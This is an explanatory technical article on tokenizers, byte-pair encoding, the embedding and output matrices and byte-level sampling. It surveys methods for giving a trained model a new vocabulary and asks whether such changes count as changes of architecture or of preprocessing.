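# Tokenizer replacement and byte-level language models: a change of architecture or of preprocessing?

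## What is a tokenizer, and which parts of a language model depend on it?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It computes with numbers rather than letters, so it needs a tokenizer to turn text into numbers and numbers back into text. The tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with the integer that marks its place in the list. Most current models are called subword models because their tokens are words and pieces of words.

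Developers can give a trained model a different tokenizer, add entries to its vocabulary for images or sound, or build a model that reads raw bytes. Whether such a change produces a new architecture or only prepares the input differently depends partly on what "architecture" means, since people use the word in several ways. Rules that restrict AI research, or that limit successor models to approved architectures, would have to specify whether tokenizer changes count as architectural. The answer also depends largely on what a tokenizer does and which parts of a model take their size or learned content from it.

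### One sentence, from text to text

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all text on the web (98%, according to Fijalkow's lecture slides, *Large Language Models*) uses the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit, space or common punctuation mark, and two to four bytes for any other character. "T" is 84, "h" is 104, "e" is 101 and a space is 32. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" has 22 characters and therefore takes 22 bytes. Its Chinese translation, 猫坐在垫子上, has only six characters but takes 18 bytes, three for each.

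The tokenizer processes this string in stages, described in *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) by Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing AI models. A normalizer may tidy the text, for instance by lowercasing it. A pre-tokenizer splits the text into rough chunks, and no token may cross from one chunk into another. A core algorithm then divides each chunk into vocabulary entries and looks up their integers, and a post-processor adds any structural markers. Only the core algorithm is mandatory, according to Hugging Face's *Components*.

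The online tutorial *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* shows "The cat sat on the mat" split into six tokens for Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba: "The", " cat", " sat", " on", " the" and " mat". Each space is part of the token that follows it, so " cat" and "cat" are usually separate vocabulary entries with different integers. The integers are arbitrary labels. In SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917, but a different tokenizer would give different numbers.

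Everything after this happens inside the model. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 successor to Qwen3.5, makes a convenient example because Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds it, publishes its dimensions. The vocabulary has room for 248,320 entries, the same as in Qwen3.5. Six integers pass through the model like this:

1. The embedding table holds one row for each vocabulary entry, and each row is a vector of 5,120 learned numbers. The model copies out the six rows that match the six integers.
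2. The backbone, 64 layers deep, rewrites these vectors layer by layer. Each position can draw on the positions before it. The vectors keep their length of 5,120 from one layer to the next.
3. The output layer is another matrix with 248,320 rows. It takes the final vector at the last position, *h*, and computes one score for each entry *i* by multiplying *h* with that entry's row: *s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h*.
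4. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). If there were only three entries, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. The software that runs the model picks a token. Qwen's recommended settings draw at random from at most the 20 most probable ones. Suppose the draw gives a full stop. The software appends its integer to the sequence, and the model runs again with seven tokens instead of six.

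A decoder turns the chosen integers back into bytes and the bytes into text. A token may hold only part of a character, so an incomplete output can contain the replacement symbol, �, as Qwen's *tokenization note* mentions.

### Byte-pair encoding

A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous, since English has over 500,000 words according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers*. The model would also have to learn from scratch that "dog" and "dogs" are related, and new words would have no entry. A vocabulary of single characters avoids these problems but makes sequences several times longer, which requires more computation because the backbone processes every token.

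The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and looked up other words in a dictionary. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, the subword systems beat a baseline that used a dictionary by up to 1.1 points from English to German and 1.3 from English to Russian. They could also produce words that had never appeared in training.

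Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and then counts again. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u + g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so its count is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, the highest of any pair. The table continues the procedure to a fourth merge.

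| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The seven letters and four merges now give a vocabulary of eleven entries. In general, the vocabulary size equals the number of symbols in the starting alphabet plus the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues point out that the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

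To cut up a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bugs" starts as b·u·g·s. The first merge turns it into b·ug·s, and none of the other three applies, so the word becomes three tokens. The word "unhug" becomes un·hug. The corpus contained no "t", so the tokenizer can't represent the first letter of "thug" and puts a marker for "unknown" in front of "hug".

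Byte-level BPE removes that failure by starting from the 256 possible byte values instead of an alphabet, so it can represent any text as tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 used this method, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks down GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. A model with a byte-level BPE tokenizer still receives mostly words and word pieces, unlike a byte-level model, which receives the bytes themselves.

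Because merges follow frequency, the tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the kinds of text that were common in its corpus. In Qwen3.5's vocabulary, the Chinese version of the cat sentence takes four tokens, fewer than the English, while the Hindi version takes nine. The tutorial also reports three tokens for a single beaver emoji and about 1.7 tokens per character for Amharic.

Two other algorithms are common. WordPiece, which Google used for its BERT model, also merges pairs, but it prefers pairs that are frequent relative to how often their parts occur, so on the corpus above it would begin with g + s rather than u + g. Unigram starts with a large set of candidate tokens and removes those whose loss least reduces the probability of the corpus. It then splits new text into the most probable sequence of tokens.

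### The matrices whose size follows the vocabulary

Two parts of the model have a dimension equal to the vocabulary size, the embedding table and the output layer. In Qwen3.8-27B each has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers:

248,320 × 5,120 = 1,271,398,400

The two matrices together hold about 2.54 billion numbers. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a record of tests with the company's own software, lists 27,781,427,952 for the whole model, including its vision components, so the matrices make up about 9.2% of it.

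The backbone's dimensions are independent of the vocabulary size. The shapes of its matrices depend on the vector length of 5,120, the inner width of 17,408, and the number and size of the attention heads. Switching to GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries would shrink the two outer matrices to about 257 million parameters each and reduce the model's total parameter count by about 7%, but all 64 layers would keep the same shape.

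The share is larger in small models because the vocabulary does not shrink with the backbone. Qwen3.5-4B's embedding table has the same 248,320 rows, each a vector of 2,560 numbers. To save parameters, Qwen ties the output layer to the embedding table, so both use one matrix. That matrix still holds about 636 million numbers, roughly 16% of a nominal four billion. By contrast, *Chapter 42*, from a university course, describes a classroom model that processes Shakespeare's text with a vocabulary of 61 characters and a mask symbol. Its embedding table has 62 × 96 = 5,952 numbers.

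The two matrices also differ in how much computation they need. Looking up an embedding only copies one row, while the output layer multiplies its input by every row. This takes about 1.27 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 2.5 billion FLOP (single arithmetic operations), for each token the model generates.

The figure of 248,320 is slightly larger than the real vocabulary. yinanxu, in *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding*, asked why an earlier Qwen model had 85 more embedding rows than its tokenizer had entries. According to the answer on Qwen's page, the team pads the table to a multiple of 128 to suit the hardware and leaves the extra rows unused. The table for the newer vocabulary seems to be padded too. T5Forst, in *Qwen3.5-9B*, posted a Qwen3.5 tokenizer's settings, in which the highest integer is 248,076. Counting from zero, that leaves 243 spare rows.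 A developer could assign new tokens to some of these without changing the shape of any matrix, though the rows would need training to be useful.

The backbone also depends on the tokenizer, because its weights were trained on text split by one particular tokenizer and have adapted to those splits. The model's context window is measured in tokens too. Qwen3.8-27B natively handles 262,144 at a time. At three to four English characters per token, a rule of thumb that Qwen gave for an earlier vocabulary, this would be roughly 790,000 to 1.05 million characters. With a tokenizer that made shorter tokens, the same model would take in less text.

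### Special tokens

Some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, mark structure rather than represent text. Training software packs several documents into one sequence, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a token placed after each document to mark its end. Another token opens each turn of a conversation, and a third closes it. When a user sends a message to a chatbot, a template wraps it in these markers along with the name of the speaker's role, and the tokenizer converts the result into integers. When the model produces the end-of-turn token, the software stops generating and the user can reply.

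Inside the model, a special token works like any other. It has a row in the embedding table and a row in the output layer, and the model learns how to use it during training. In the tokenizer, however, a developer reserves its entry by hand instead of letting the merge procedure find it. T5Forst's copy of the settings lists 33 such additions, with integers from 248,044 upward. They mark turns, images, video, sound, calls to outside tools and the model's reasoning before an answer. Only 21 of them are flagged as "special" in the file. The tool and reasoning markers are not, although they also mark structure.

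### Why the tokenizer comes first

Developers fit the tokenizer and freeze it before they train the model. This order is partly necessary because the model trains on the integers that the tokenizer produces, and its input and output matrices need a known number of rows. The training method is also poorly suited to choosing a vocabulary, because it reduces prediction error by adjusting billions of numbers by tiny amounts, while BPE uses pair counts to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to add "ug" to the vocabulary.

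Freezing the tokenizer matters because the model learns each embedding row for a specific token. Row 9906 of SmolLM3's embedding table contains what the model has learned about "Hello". The number is arbitrary. A developer could shuffle all the integers, shuffle the rows of both matrices to match, and get a model that behaved exactly as before. If only the tokenizer changed, the model would look up another token's row for "Hello" and receive nonsense. Hugging Face therefore tells users to load a model with the vocabulary it was originally trained with.

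Early users treated the tokenizer as separate from the model. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) fitted BPE once on the whole training set, applied the same mapping to all later data, and described this as a preprocessing step. Sennrich and colleagues, however, had earlier called their subword approach an "architecture".

### Weights, further training and bits per byte

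A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, including every entry of the embedding table, the backbone and the output layer. The model's layout, meaning the number of layers and the shapes of the matrices, stays the same during training. The tokenizer's merge list also comes from data, but it is not among the weights.

Continued training takes the weights of an existing model and trains them further, often on new data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. In a common form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. This is straightforward only when the two models have the same vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens.

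Different vocabularies also make it hard to compare how well two models predict. The standard measure of prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit: a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/16 costs four. But an average per token flatters a model with short tokens, since each one leaves less to guess. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes:

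bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(token) / number of bytes

If one model cuts "The cat sat on the mat" into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, its total error is 6 × 4 = 24 bits, or 1.09 bits per byte over 22 bytes. If another model cuts the sentence into eleven shorter tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its total error is 11 × 2 = 22 bits, or 1.00 bit per byte. The second model seems to have half the error when measured per token, but its error per byte is only about 8% lower.

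Training reports often give the error per token in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits, so an error of 2 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token. That is 0.96 bits per byte if the average token covers three bytes, and 0.72 if it covers four.

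## What tests separate architecture from preprocessing?

Programmers already have a working definition of a model's architecture. *How do Transformers work?*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, describes it as a skeleton that specifies every layer and what each one computes. A checkpoint is a set of weights for that architecture. For example, BERT is an architecture, and bert-base-cased is a checkpoint that Google trained for it.

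Hugging Face's software follows the same division. According to the company's *Loading models*, each model has a modeling file, which defines the layers and their mathematical operations, and a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The program builds the model from these settings, so a developer can change the vocabulary size without editing the definition of any layer. The developer can change the number of layers the same way, so by this definition even a 128-layer version of Qwen3.8-27B would have the same architecture as the real 64-layer model. Hugging Face also lists bert-base-uncased as a checkpoint of BERT. Its tokenizer lowercases text, while the tokenizer of bert-base-cased, another BERT model, does not, so two models with different tokenizers can share an architecture.

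In this scheme the tokenizer is separate from the model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* requires a configuration, a model and a "preprocessing class", which for text is the tokenizer. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024), a workshop paper, also calls tokenization a preprocessing procedure.

But a tokenizer has its own structure. In December 2025 Hugging Face reorganized its tokenizers so that developers first define the stages, such as the normalizer and the core algorithm, and then fill in the vocabulary and merges. It called the stages the tokenizer's architecture and the rest its trained parameters. Its course had already made a looser comparison, calling the algorithm "a bit like the architecture of the model" and the vocabulary "a bit like the weights". On this analogy, fitting BPE to a new corpus retrains the tokenizer and switching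 from BPE to Unigram changes the tokenizer's architecture, but we can't tell from this how either change affects the model.

Researchers don't all use "architecture" in Hugging Face's sense. In *Bolmo*, a paper on turning subword models into byte-level ones, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) discuss changing the tokenizer among techniques that alter a model's architecture with extra training. They also object to the common label "tokenizer-free" for byte-level models, because they regard UTF-8 as the tokenizer and the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. Hugging Face even has a tokenizer class for CANINE, a character-level model that its developers presented as "tokenization-free". So a byte-level model does have a tokenizer, but a very simple one that doesn't have to be fitted to data.

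### Five tests

Someone who calls a change "architectural" may have any of five properties in mind, and each can be checked separately.

1. The code test: does the code that defines the layers change? This is Hugging Face's definition turned into a question.
2. The shape test: do the number or the shapes of the weights change? A saved model lists its matrices by name, so anyone who has both files can compare them.
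3. The reuse test: do the remaining weights still work? To find out, a developer copies every weight that the old and new models have in common, does no further training, and measures the prediction error in bits per byte. The answer is a matter of degree.
4. The learning test: does the model learn how to segment text in the same training as everything else? Subword models do not. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, call tokenization the only major step that widely used models have not fully integrated into end-to-end training. There are intermediate cases too, since some byte-level models learn their own boundaries while others learn to imitate those of an existing tokenizer.
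5. The compute test: does the computation spent per unit of text change? The unit has to be something like a byte, because the size of a token depends on the tokenizer. As Minixhofer and colleagues point out, a standard model spends the same amount on every token it reads, so a tokenizer that makes shorter tokens raises the cost of the same text.

### A vocabulary that grows by 1,000 entries

The tests can disagree even about a small change. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 entries to the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B.

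The layer code stays the same. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, has a function called *resize_token_embeddings* that resizes the embedding table and output layer of an existing model.

The shapes change because the model's embedding table seems to have only 243 spare rows. The developer needs 757 more, or 768 to keep the number of rows a multiple of 128. Across the two matrices, 768 extra rows add 2 × 768 × 5,120 = 7,864,320 numbers, about 0.03% of the model. Adding only 200 entries would have changed no shapes, since they would have fitted into the spare rows, so the shape test looks rather arbitrary for small additions.

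Whether the old weights still work depends on the starting values of the new embedding rows. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the smallest GPT-2 and left every old weight unchanged. The software filled the new rows with small random numbers. When Hewitt gave the model the words "Dogs are great because they are", it produced only the new names, mostly "Aragorn". This model gives ordinary tokens large negative scores, but the near-zero rows gave the new names scores near zero, so the names took almost all the probability. GPT-2 large did not have this problem.

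Hewitt's remedy is to set each new row to the average of the old ones. Call the number of old entries *n*, their scores *s*ⱼ, and the sum of their exponentials *Z* = Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). The new entry's score is then the average of the old scores. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so:

exp(*s*_new) ≤ *Z* / *n*

A thousand such entries add at most 1,000*Z*/*n* to the sum. With *n* around 248,000, each old token's probability falls by at most 0.4% of its previous value. This guarantee holds only until a new token appears in the input, because the backbone was never trained on that token's embedding.

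After the expansion, the answer to the learning test is still no, because the tokenizer is fixed outside the model's training. The result of the compute test depends on the text. Hewitt's expansion shortened the sentence "Aragorn told Frodo to mind Lothlorien" from twelve GPT-2 tokens to six, which halves the number of backbone steps. On text without any new entries, the backbone does the same work as before, and Qwen's enlarged output layer does about 0.3% more.

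So one test clearly registers a change, two do not, and two depend on the details. Laws and treaties may define architecture differently again.

### A tokenized model as a distribution over strings

Gastaldi and colleagues define a tokenizer as a pair of maps. The encoder τ turns a string into a sequence of tokens, and the decoder κ turns a sequence of tokens into a string. The trained model supplies *q*, a probability distribution over token sequences. The probability of a string *s* is then:

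*p*(*s*) = Σ *q*(*t*), summed over every token sequence *t* for which κ(*t*) = *s*

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) call this a tokenized language model in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. The encoder produces the training data from which the model learns *q*, so it matters even though it does not appear in the formula.

The formula sums over token sequences because many of them can spell the same string. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 78 ways to write "Hello, world", including one that begins with "Hell" and "o". The encoder produces only one of them, and Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives that one nearly all the probability. The others get a little probability because softmax can't output an exact zero.

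Gastaldi and colleagues proved when modelling text through tokens is sound. As a model's estimate of the distribution of token sequences approaches the truth, its estimate of the distribution of strings does too if and only if encoding and then decoding leaves the distribution of strings unchanged. A normalizer that lowercases text can break this condition. If 30% of the texts in a corpus are the word "Polish" and 70% are the word "polish", they all become "polish" after lowercasing, and no amount of training will recover the 30%. Byte-level BPE without a normalizer satisfies the condition for any corpus because decoding returns the original bytes.

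*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows that every tokenized model has a statistically equivalent byte-level counterpart, which gives each complete text the same probability as the original does. The term "byte-level" can therefore describe how a model computes or only how someone queries it.

### Prompts that end in mid-word

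The equivalence holds for complete texts but fails for prompts in ordinary software, which encodes the prompt on its own. This forces a token boundary at the end of the prompt, even where the tokenizer would not have put one in the full text. As a result, the probability of the next byte given the prompt's tokens differs from its probability given the prompt's bytes, a difference that Phan and colleagues call tokenization bias.

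They illustrate it with a language of two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens, "A", "B" and "AA". Suppose an A follows another A 60% of the time. The tokenizer merges each such pair into "AA", so in the training data the token "A" never comes directly before another A. If a user types "A", the model gives a second A a probability of zero instead of 60%.

Real models make the same kind of error. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it put a probability of 0.98 on " one", the start of "one-eyed man is king". When the prompt ended with a space, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005 and the model wrote about "ills of the world". In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), Hayase, Liu and colleagues gave OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the prompt "Hello wor". The model gave "ld" a probability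 of only 0.0005, because its training data always had " world" as a single token.

English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by not ending a prompt with a space or half a word. Hayase and colleagues note that this doesn't work in Chinese and Japanese, where a token may span several words and no spaces mark a safe place to stop. Code editors also routinely ask for completions in the middle of a name.

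A common remedy, token healing, removes the prompt's last token and lets the model pick a replacement that begins with the same characters. It works for the proverb but not for "Hello, worl". GPT-2's tokenizer ends that prompt with the single letter "l", so removing one token still leaves the bad split after " wor". The model's most likely continuation was "worlwide".

### Sampling bytes from an unchanged model

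The exact solution is to consider all the token sequences that could have produced the prompt, including those whose last token extends past the end of the prompt. For "Hello wor", these are mainly "Hello" followed by any token that starts with " wor". The table uses the probability of 0.03 that Hayase and colleagues measured for " world" after "Hello". The other three values are invented, and a real vocabulary would have more candidates.

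| What follows "Hello" | Probability | Next byte after "Hello wor" |
|---|---|---|
| " world" | 0.0300 | l |
| " work" | 0.0012 | k |
| " word" | 0.0006 | d |
| " wor", then another token | 0.0002 | depends on the next token |

The four probabilities add up to 0.0320. Given that the text starts with "Hello wor", the chance that it continues with "ld" as part of " world" is 0.0300 / 0.0320, or about 94%. The ordinary method, which uses only the last row, gave 0.05%.

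To generate text byte by byte, the program adds up the probabilities for each possible next byte, draws one, and deletes the rows with a different next byte. If it draws "l", it deletes the rows for " work" and " word". It then extends any sequence that has no bytes left and repeats the procedure. It can instead draw a whole row from the table once and continue with ordinary tokens, which repairs the end of the prompt with less computation than sampling every byte.

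None of this changes the model's layer code, matrix shapes or weights, and the tokenizer remains fixed. Only the result of the compute test changes. A system that accepts and produces bytes may therefore contain an ordinary subword model.

Models predict nearly as well after the conversion. On English text, Hayase and colleagues measured 0.87 bits per character for the converted OLMo2-1B, against 0.85 for the original predicting tokens and 6.94 for the naive method of encoding the prompt and reading off the next character. Phan and colleagues compared token and byte versions of three models on five benchmarks, and in 13 of the 15 comparisons the scores differed by 0.3 points or less. Both exceptions involved Llama 2 7B, which lost 1.6 points on a question-answering test and 2.6 on school mathematics problems.

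Conversion to bytes also lets developers combine models with different vocabularies. Hayase and colleagues took the difference between OLMo2-1B's predictions before and after instruction training and added it to the predictions of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's score on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the small tuned model scored only 51.9% alone. This transferred the effects of training between models with different tokenizers without changing either model's weights.

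### The cost of exact byte probabilities

Considering every possible token sequence is impractical for long prompts because the number of sequences can grow exponentially with length. Vieira and colleagues counted 36,608 for "Hello, worl" alone. Their practical version keeps only the most probable candidates at each step, which introduces a small error but makes the running time grow linearly with the length of the text.

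Phan and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues instead discard every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. This is exact except for the small probability that a trained model wrongly assigns to such sequences. It saves a lot of work because BPE looks only a limited distance ahead, so there is only one valid way to split the prompt except in its last few tokens.

Hayase and colleagues compared how many tokens a model must process, on average, for random 100-character passages. Plain encoding required 23.5 tokens, while the full set of sequences would have required about 2 × 10³⁰. Phan and colleagues' method required 73.0, or 25.6 when it reused stored results, and Hayase and colleagues' method required 24.2. Repairing the end of a prompt therefore adds almost no computation.

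Generating a whole text byte by byte takes more computation, because the model has to do some work for each byte instead of each token. Hayase and colleagues put the increase at a factor close to the number of bytes in a token, and their English sample averaged about 4.5 characters per token. Phan and colleagues also report heavy memory use. The slowdown can be much larger in practice. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of models trained with different tokenizers, applied the method of Phan and colleagues to one of its models, and scoring 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a standard evaluation.

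## Can a trained model be given a new vocabulary?

Developers usually want a new vocabulary because the old one handles some language badly. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a 37-character sentence in Odia, an Indian language. The tokenizer of the language model Mistral Nemo splits it into 99 tokens because none of its 131,000 entries contains an Odia character. A tokenizer of the same size with entries for Indian scripts needs 21. Mistral Nemo therefore takes almost five times as many backbone steps to read the sentence as it would with the second tokenizer.

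Training a new model from scratch would fix this but takes a great deal of compute. Keeping the backbone and changing the vocabulary around it takes much less, and researchers have done so successfully on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Expansion, pruning and replacement

Vocabulary expansion keeps the old entries and adds new ones, while pruning deletes entries. Tokenizer replacement installs a different tokenizer with its own vocabulary, although the old and new vocabularies usually share many entries.

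Developers often expand a vocabulary by fitting a second tokenizer to text in the new language and appending the entries the first one lacks. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, found that many of these entries are useless. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so if the old merges turn "information" into "inform" and "ation", the new entries "infor" and "mation" will never appear in that word. They instead split the new text with the existing tokenizer and resume the original merge procedure where it stopped, so each new entry is built from tokens that occur side by side. They compared the methods on 70 languages, adding 32,000 entries to Qwen 2.5's vocabulary. On average, 20.9% of the entries from the usual method never occurred in 10,000 documents in the target language, compared with 7.0% for continued merging.

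Careless pruning also leaves useless entries. In the "hug" vocabulary, the tokenizer forms "hug" by merging "h" and "ug". If a developer deleted "ug", "hug" would stay on the list but the tokenizer could no longer form it. Purason and colleagues therefore delete only entries that no other merge uses, starting with the rarest. They removed 80,000 of the 128,000 entries of Llama 3.1 8B without a noticeable loss on tests in Estonian and English, the two languages they chose to preserve.

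Pruning can also make room for new entries. Purason and colleagues replaced 16,000 entries in Llama 3.2's vocabulary with Estonian ones and trained the model further on 24 billion characters, half Estonian and half English. The new vocabulary reduced this text from 7.2 billion tokens to 5.3 billion, which cut training time by 26%. At 1 billion parameters, the modified model did about as well as one trained further on the same text with the old tokenizer. At 3 billion, it did slightly worse on two Estonian tests, including reading comprehension (48.7% against 52.9%, with overlapping margins of error).

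### Averaging the old pieces

Every new token needs a row in the embedding table and another in the output layer. Hewitt initializes these rows to the average of all the old ones, which prevents the model from giving new tokens too much probability but provides no information about what they mean. Initializing them from each token's own text is better.

Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, illustrate this with the German word "Geschwindigkeit" (speed). They were adapting Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, whose tokenizer splits the word into "G", "esch", "wind" and "igkeit". Their German tokenizer has a single entry for it. The new row is the average of the rows for the four pieces. If each row had only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

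| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| G | (2, 0) |
| esch | (0, 4) |
| wind | (6, 2) |
| igkeit | (4, −2) |
| Geschwindigkeit | (12/4, 4/4) = (3, 1) |

They do the same for the output layer, and tokens in both vocabularies keep their old rows. The average is crude because it ignores the order of the four pieces.

The starting values of the new embedding rows make a large difference. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues compared three ways of changing Whisper's vocabulary before further training, on 17 languages. Replacing the whole vocabulary, with new rows copied or averaged from the old ones, gave a median character error rate of 7.4%. The same replacement with random rows gave 15.1%. Extending the vocabulary, which added new entries to the old ones, gave 15.7%.

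The last result is surprising because the extended vocabulary also started from averages. Its new merges came after all of Whisper's old ones, so the useless entries that Purason and colleagues describe may be the cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

The retraining in the main experiments used a modest amount of data, with at most 100 hours of transcribed speech and about 500,000 lines of text per language. The full procedure with a new tokenizer beat the original Whisper on only 69 of the 102 languages, compared with 65 for ordinary further training with the old tokenizer. The new tokenizer helped most on languages where Whisper had been weak.

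### Similar tokens, predicted embeddings and sparse reconstruction

A piece of a word can have a meaning unrelated to the whole, like "wind" in "Geschwindigkeit", the German for "speed". FOCUS, a 2023 method by Dobler and de Melo, instead uses tokens that appear in both vocabularies and have meanings similar to the new token's. It measures similarity using a separate, simpler set of word vectors that covers both vocabularies. The new token's row is an average of the shared tokens' rows, weighted by similarity. If "Geschwindigkeit" were close only to "Tempo" and "speed", its row might be 0.6 times the row for "Tempo" plus 0.4 times the row for "speed".

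Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, trained a second neural network to predict the rows. It reads the old embeddings of a token's pieces, in order, and outputs one row for the embedding table and one for the output layer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program makes up a tokenizer. It counts the short strings in a pool of texts, adds random noise to the counts and takes the highest-scoring strings as the vocabulary.
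2. The network predicts rows for every entry in this vocabulary.
3. The language model, with these rows in place and its backbone frozen, predicts some text.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error.

After 200,000 training steps with changing tokenizers, the network can produce embedding rows for a tokenizer that wasn't used in training. For Mistral 7B this took roughly 3 billion tokens of text, and the developer doesn't have to repeat it for each new tokenizer, only for each new model.

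Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić replaced Mistral 7B's tokenizer with GPT-2's for five tests of knowledge and reasoning, and with the tokenizer of the coding model StarCoder for programming tests. They measured average scores immediately after the swap and again after about 800 million tokens of further training.

| Mistral 7B | Knowledge and reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9 | 28.1 |
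| FOCUS, no further training | 55.6 | 13.3 |
| Predicted rows, no further training | 73.0 | 23.2 |
| FOCUS, 800 million tokens | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| Predicted rows, 800 million tokens | 74.9 | 27.6 |

With good starting values, the model keeps most of its ability when both outer matrices are replaced, even before it has trained on the new tokens. The loss was much larger in some other languages. With a Russian tokenizer, Mistral's score on a translated version of the MMLU exam fell from 49.9% to 35.1%.

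The same network also worked on a chat version of Mistral 7B, although it was trained with only the base model. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers from 1 to 10, the chat model's score fell from 7.33 to 6.56. With FOCUS, it fell to 5.03.

Even exact copies of the old embeddings can be wrong for a new tokenizer. In one experiment, they kept GPT-2's vocabulary but changed the rule for splitting text into tokens. The model's error rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character with the original embeddings, but only to 0.964 with predicted ones. A token's embedding evidently reflects the contexts in which the old tokenizer used it as well as the text it stands for.

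A fourth method uses embeddings from another model that already has the new tokens. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025), by Goddard and Neto, calls this model the donor. The donor's embedding for a new token can't be copied directly, because the two models use different coordinates. But both models have embeddings for the tokens they share, and these tend to be arranged in similar ways, as if one set were a rotated copy of the other.

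Orthogonal matching pursuit describes the new token as a weighted combination of shared ones. In the donor, it picks the shared token whose vector best matches the new token's vector and calculates the best weight for it. It then picks another token to match the remainder, recalculates all the weights, and repeats this until it has a small, fixed number of tokens. Finally, it applies the same weights to those tokens' vectors in the other model.

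Suppose the shared tokens A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the donor model, and the new token has the vector (3, 2), which is 3A + 2B. If A and B have the vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the other model, the transplanted vector is 3 × (0, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (−2, 3). This is the donor's vector rotated by 90 degrees, the same rotation that separates the two models' vectors for A and B.

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used this method for *Tucano 2*, a family of Portuguese models. They replaced the 151,000-entry vocabulary of three Qwen3 base models with 49,000 entries suited to Portuguese. This removed about 68% of the embedding parameters and shrank the 4-billion-parameter model to 3.7 billion. Immediately after the replacement, the models kept much of their score on hard exam questions but got worse at easier tests that depend on fluent prediction.

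Corrêa and colleagues then trained them on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese, less than 0.3% of the amount used to train Qwen. The 3.7-billion model scored 59.2 overall on Portuguese tests, against 57.9 for the original. It gained on the easy set and lost about two points on the hard one. The overall gain can't be attributed to the new tokenizer alone, because the original model did not receive the extra Portuguese training.

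### Distillation between different vocabularies

Further training on ordinary text teaches the model to use its new tokens, but it also shifts the model's behaviour towards the content of that text. To preserve the old behaviour, the modified model can be trained to imitate the original.

Standard distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token *t*:

loss = Σₜ *p*_teacher(*t*) · log(*p*_teacher(*t*) / *p*_student(*t*))

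When the vocabularies differ, some terms of this sum have no counterpart, and the positions don't match either. After the same text, the teacher may be about to predict a whole word while the student is halfway through it.

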